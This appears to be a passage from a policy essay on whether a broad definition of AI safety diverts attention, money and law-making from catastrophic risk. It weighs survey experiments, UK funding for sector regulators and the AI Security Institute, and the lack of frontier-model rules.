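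The existential headlines worked as intended. On a five-point scale, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of immediate harm was less consistent:

- In the first study, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The effect was smaller in the third study and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.
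- In the second study, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is what a distraction effect would look like. The result narrowly missed significance after the same correction, and the third study did not reproduce it.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% standard, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

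The experiments are good evidence of how people react just after reading a few headlines, but they can't show what years of news coverage might do. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas real attention is limited, especially in institutions such as parliamentary committees. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

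The important question for dilution is whether hearing about present harms makes people worry less about catastrophe. No published test of this has come to light, though one may exist. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms. The text of their article does not estimate how this affected concern about existential risk, but the data are public, so another researcher could calculate the effect.

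The closest evidence comes from Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups. They argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They report that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. But someone who starts to worry about losing a job to AI may or may not support rules against engineered pathogens.

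*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The first Zurich study fits this idea, since reading about existential risk also made people slightly more worried about immediate harm. It is plausible but untested that reading about immediate harm makes people more worried about existential risk. If it does, a broad definition would help people who fear catastrophe.

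Some regulators have recently focused more on catastrophic risk, as Bailey's September article shows. A broad definition didn't prevent this shift, though it probably didn't cause it either, since the Bank of England changed its focus in response to Claude Mythos.

### Money and staff

The British government has spent far more on studying frontier models than on helping regulators deal with AI. In 2023 it gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024, the government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced £10 million to train and equip the sector regulators.

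The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" that May. An equal split among 14 regulators would give each roughly £714,000, which the committee calculated was about 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported annual UK turnover, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Ministers were still working out how to distribute the money at the time, and planned to allocate it over two financial years, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks the UK Parliament.

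| Recipient | Amount | Period or announcement | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier taskforce, later the institute | £100 million | Announced 2023 | Research on foundation models |
| Sector regulators | £10 million | 2024/25 and 2025/26 | Skills and tools to deal with AI |
| Sector regulators | £2.7 million | Announced September 2025 | Faster approval and sale of new technology |
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Running the institute |
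| AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Maintaining current operations |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |

The institute's £66 million for 2025/26 was about 13 times the yearly average of the £10 million regulators' fund and nearly four times the Equality and Human Rights Commission's £17.1 million budget. Because regulators are short of resources, much of their enforcement happens only after problems occur, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

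These figures give an incomplete comparison of what Britain spends on the two kinds of harm. Regulators also pay for AI work from their ordinary budgets, and the AI Security Institute has studied some social effects. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, while Ofcom alone has about 60 AI specialists, so the gap in expert staff is proportionally smaller than the gap in special funding.

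Even the small sums for regulators have not gone mainly to preventing domain harm. In 2025 the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* justified the £2.7 million as a way to simplify regulation and bring products to market sooner. It did not say whether the money was part of the earlier £10 million. The energy regulator was to build an AI tool that would speed up approvals for clean energy projects. The AI Capability Fund gave £800,000 to the DRCF, a forum of digital regulators, towards a digital library to help innovators follow the rules (DRCF, 2025), and £261,028 to the nuclear regulator for AI trials (ONR, 2025). In May 2026 a minister described the fund as support for regulators' own use of AI tools (Parallel Parliament, *Regulatory Innovation Office*, 2026).

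The institute's budget doesn't fit the dilution theory either. In October 2025, the science and technology department planned to cut it from £66 million to £60 million a year, or 9% before inflation (DSIT, 2025). The government had already renamed the institute and dropped bias from its work, so a narrower definition did not protect its funding.

A year later the government changed direction. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the extra £120 million. If that covers the same four years as the existing plan, it raises the total by half. The package also included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. By comparison, it offered £10 million a year to study how AI will affect jobs. The new models' hacking ability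 and the break-in at Hugging Face explain this increase better than any change in the meaning of "safety".

The boundary between safety and industrial policy in this package deserves more attention. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the Budget four days later included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms combined. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits could help scientists protect people from dangerous pathogens, but they also make a public laboratory that works on catastrophic risk partly dependent on two of the companies whose models create that risk.

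A broad definition could still take people away from frontier work, since few experts know how to test advanced models. If 14 regulators each wanted five such experts, they would need 70, which is most of the institute's technical staff. Regulators on frozen budgets can't hire on that scale. The institute lends some expertise, for example to the workplace regulator, but that project concerns industries where accidents can be very large.

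There is less evidence about staffing at the labs. Albergotti noted in 2024 that Google had moved most of an AI ethics team into its trust and safety team. OpenAI reportedly disbanded its catastrophic risk team in 2026, though the company disputes this. Neither report shows that managers moved staff from work on catastrophic risk to work on everyday harm because the definition of safety had widened.

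### Legal authority

In law, dilution would mean that governments rely on sector regulators instead of writing rules for frontier models. But governments can do both, and the UK government of the day expected to need to. In February 2024 it gave regulators £10 million and, in the same announcement, made the case for future binding requirements on the most advanced general-purpose models.

Some governments have adopted both a broad definition of AI risk and rules for frontier developers. The European Union defines AI risk very broadly and also places duties on the developers of the most capable models, and California has a frontier law alongside its consumer protection law. The Trump administration defines the risk much more narrowly but opposes a new AI regulator. If a broad definition displaced frontier rules, governments with narrower definitions should be more likely to have them. But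 three governments are a small sample, and their general attitudes to regulation probably explain more than their definitions do.

Britain is the best evidence that a broad definition draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Nearly three years after the 2024 announcement, it still has no binding requirements for frontier models. When asked in February 2026 whether British AI regulation was adequate, a minister said the government wanted the "vast majority" of AI systems regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Ministers can easily answer calls for a frontier law by pointing to a dozen regulators already working on AI, even though none of those regulators can examine a model before its release.

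But when the business secretary rejected compulsory testing before release, his stated concern was access to the best American models. That concern would be just as strong if "AI safety" meant only catastrophic risk. Ministers have also been pushing the sector regulators towards faster adoption. In a letter published by the CAA, the aviation regulator, the government asked for a plan by May 2026 to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", with approval processes suited to continually updated products. Regulators of everyday harm and supporters of frontier rules therefore both compete with the goal of economic growth for ministers' support, probably more than they compete with each other.

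In October, ministers proposed a clause on inspecting AI companies, and what happens to it will be a clearer test. If ministers withdraw it because they think the existing regulators are enough, that will be direct evidence that reliance on sector bodies has displaced frontier rules. If Parliament passes it and the sector regulators keep their powers, Britain will have both frontier rules and sector regulation. If ministers drop it to protect trade or access to American models, the broad definition of safety will have had little to do with their decision.
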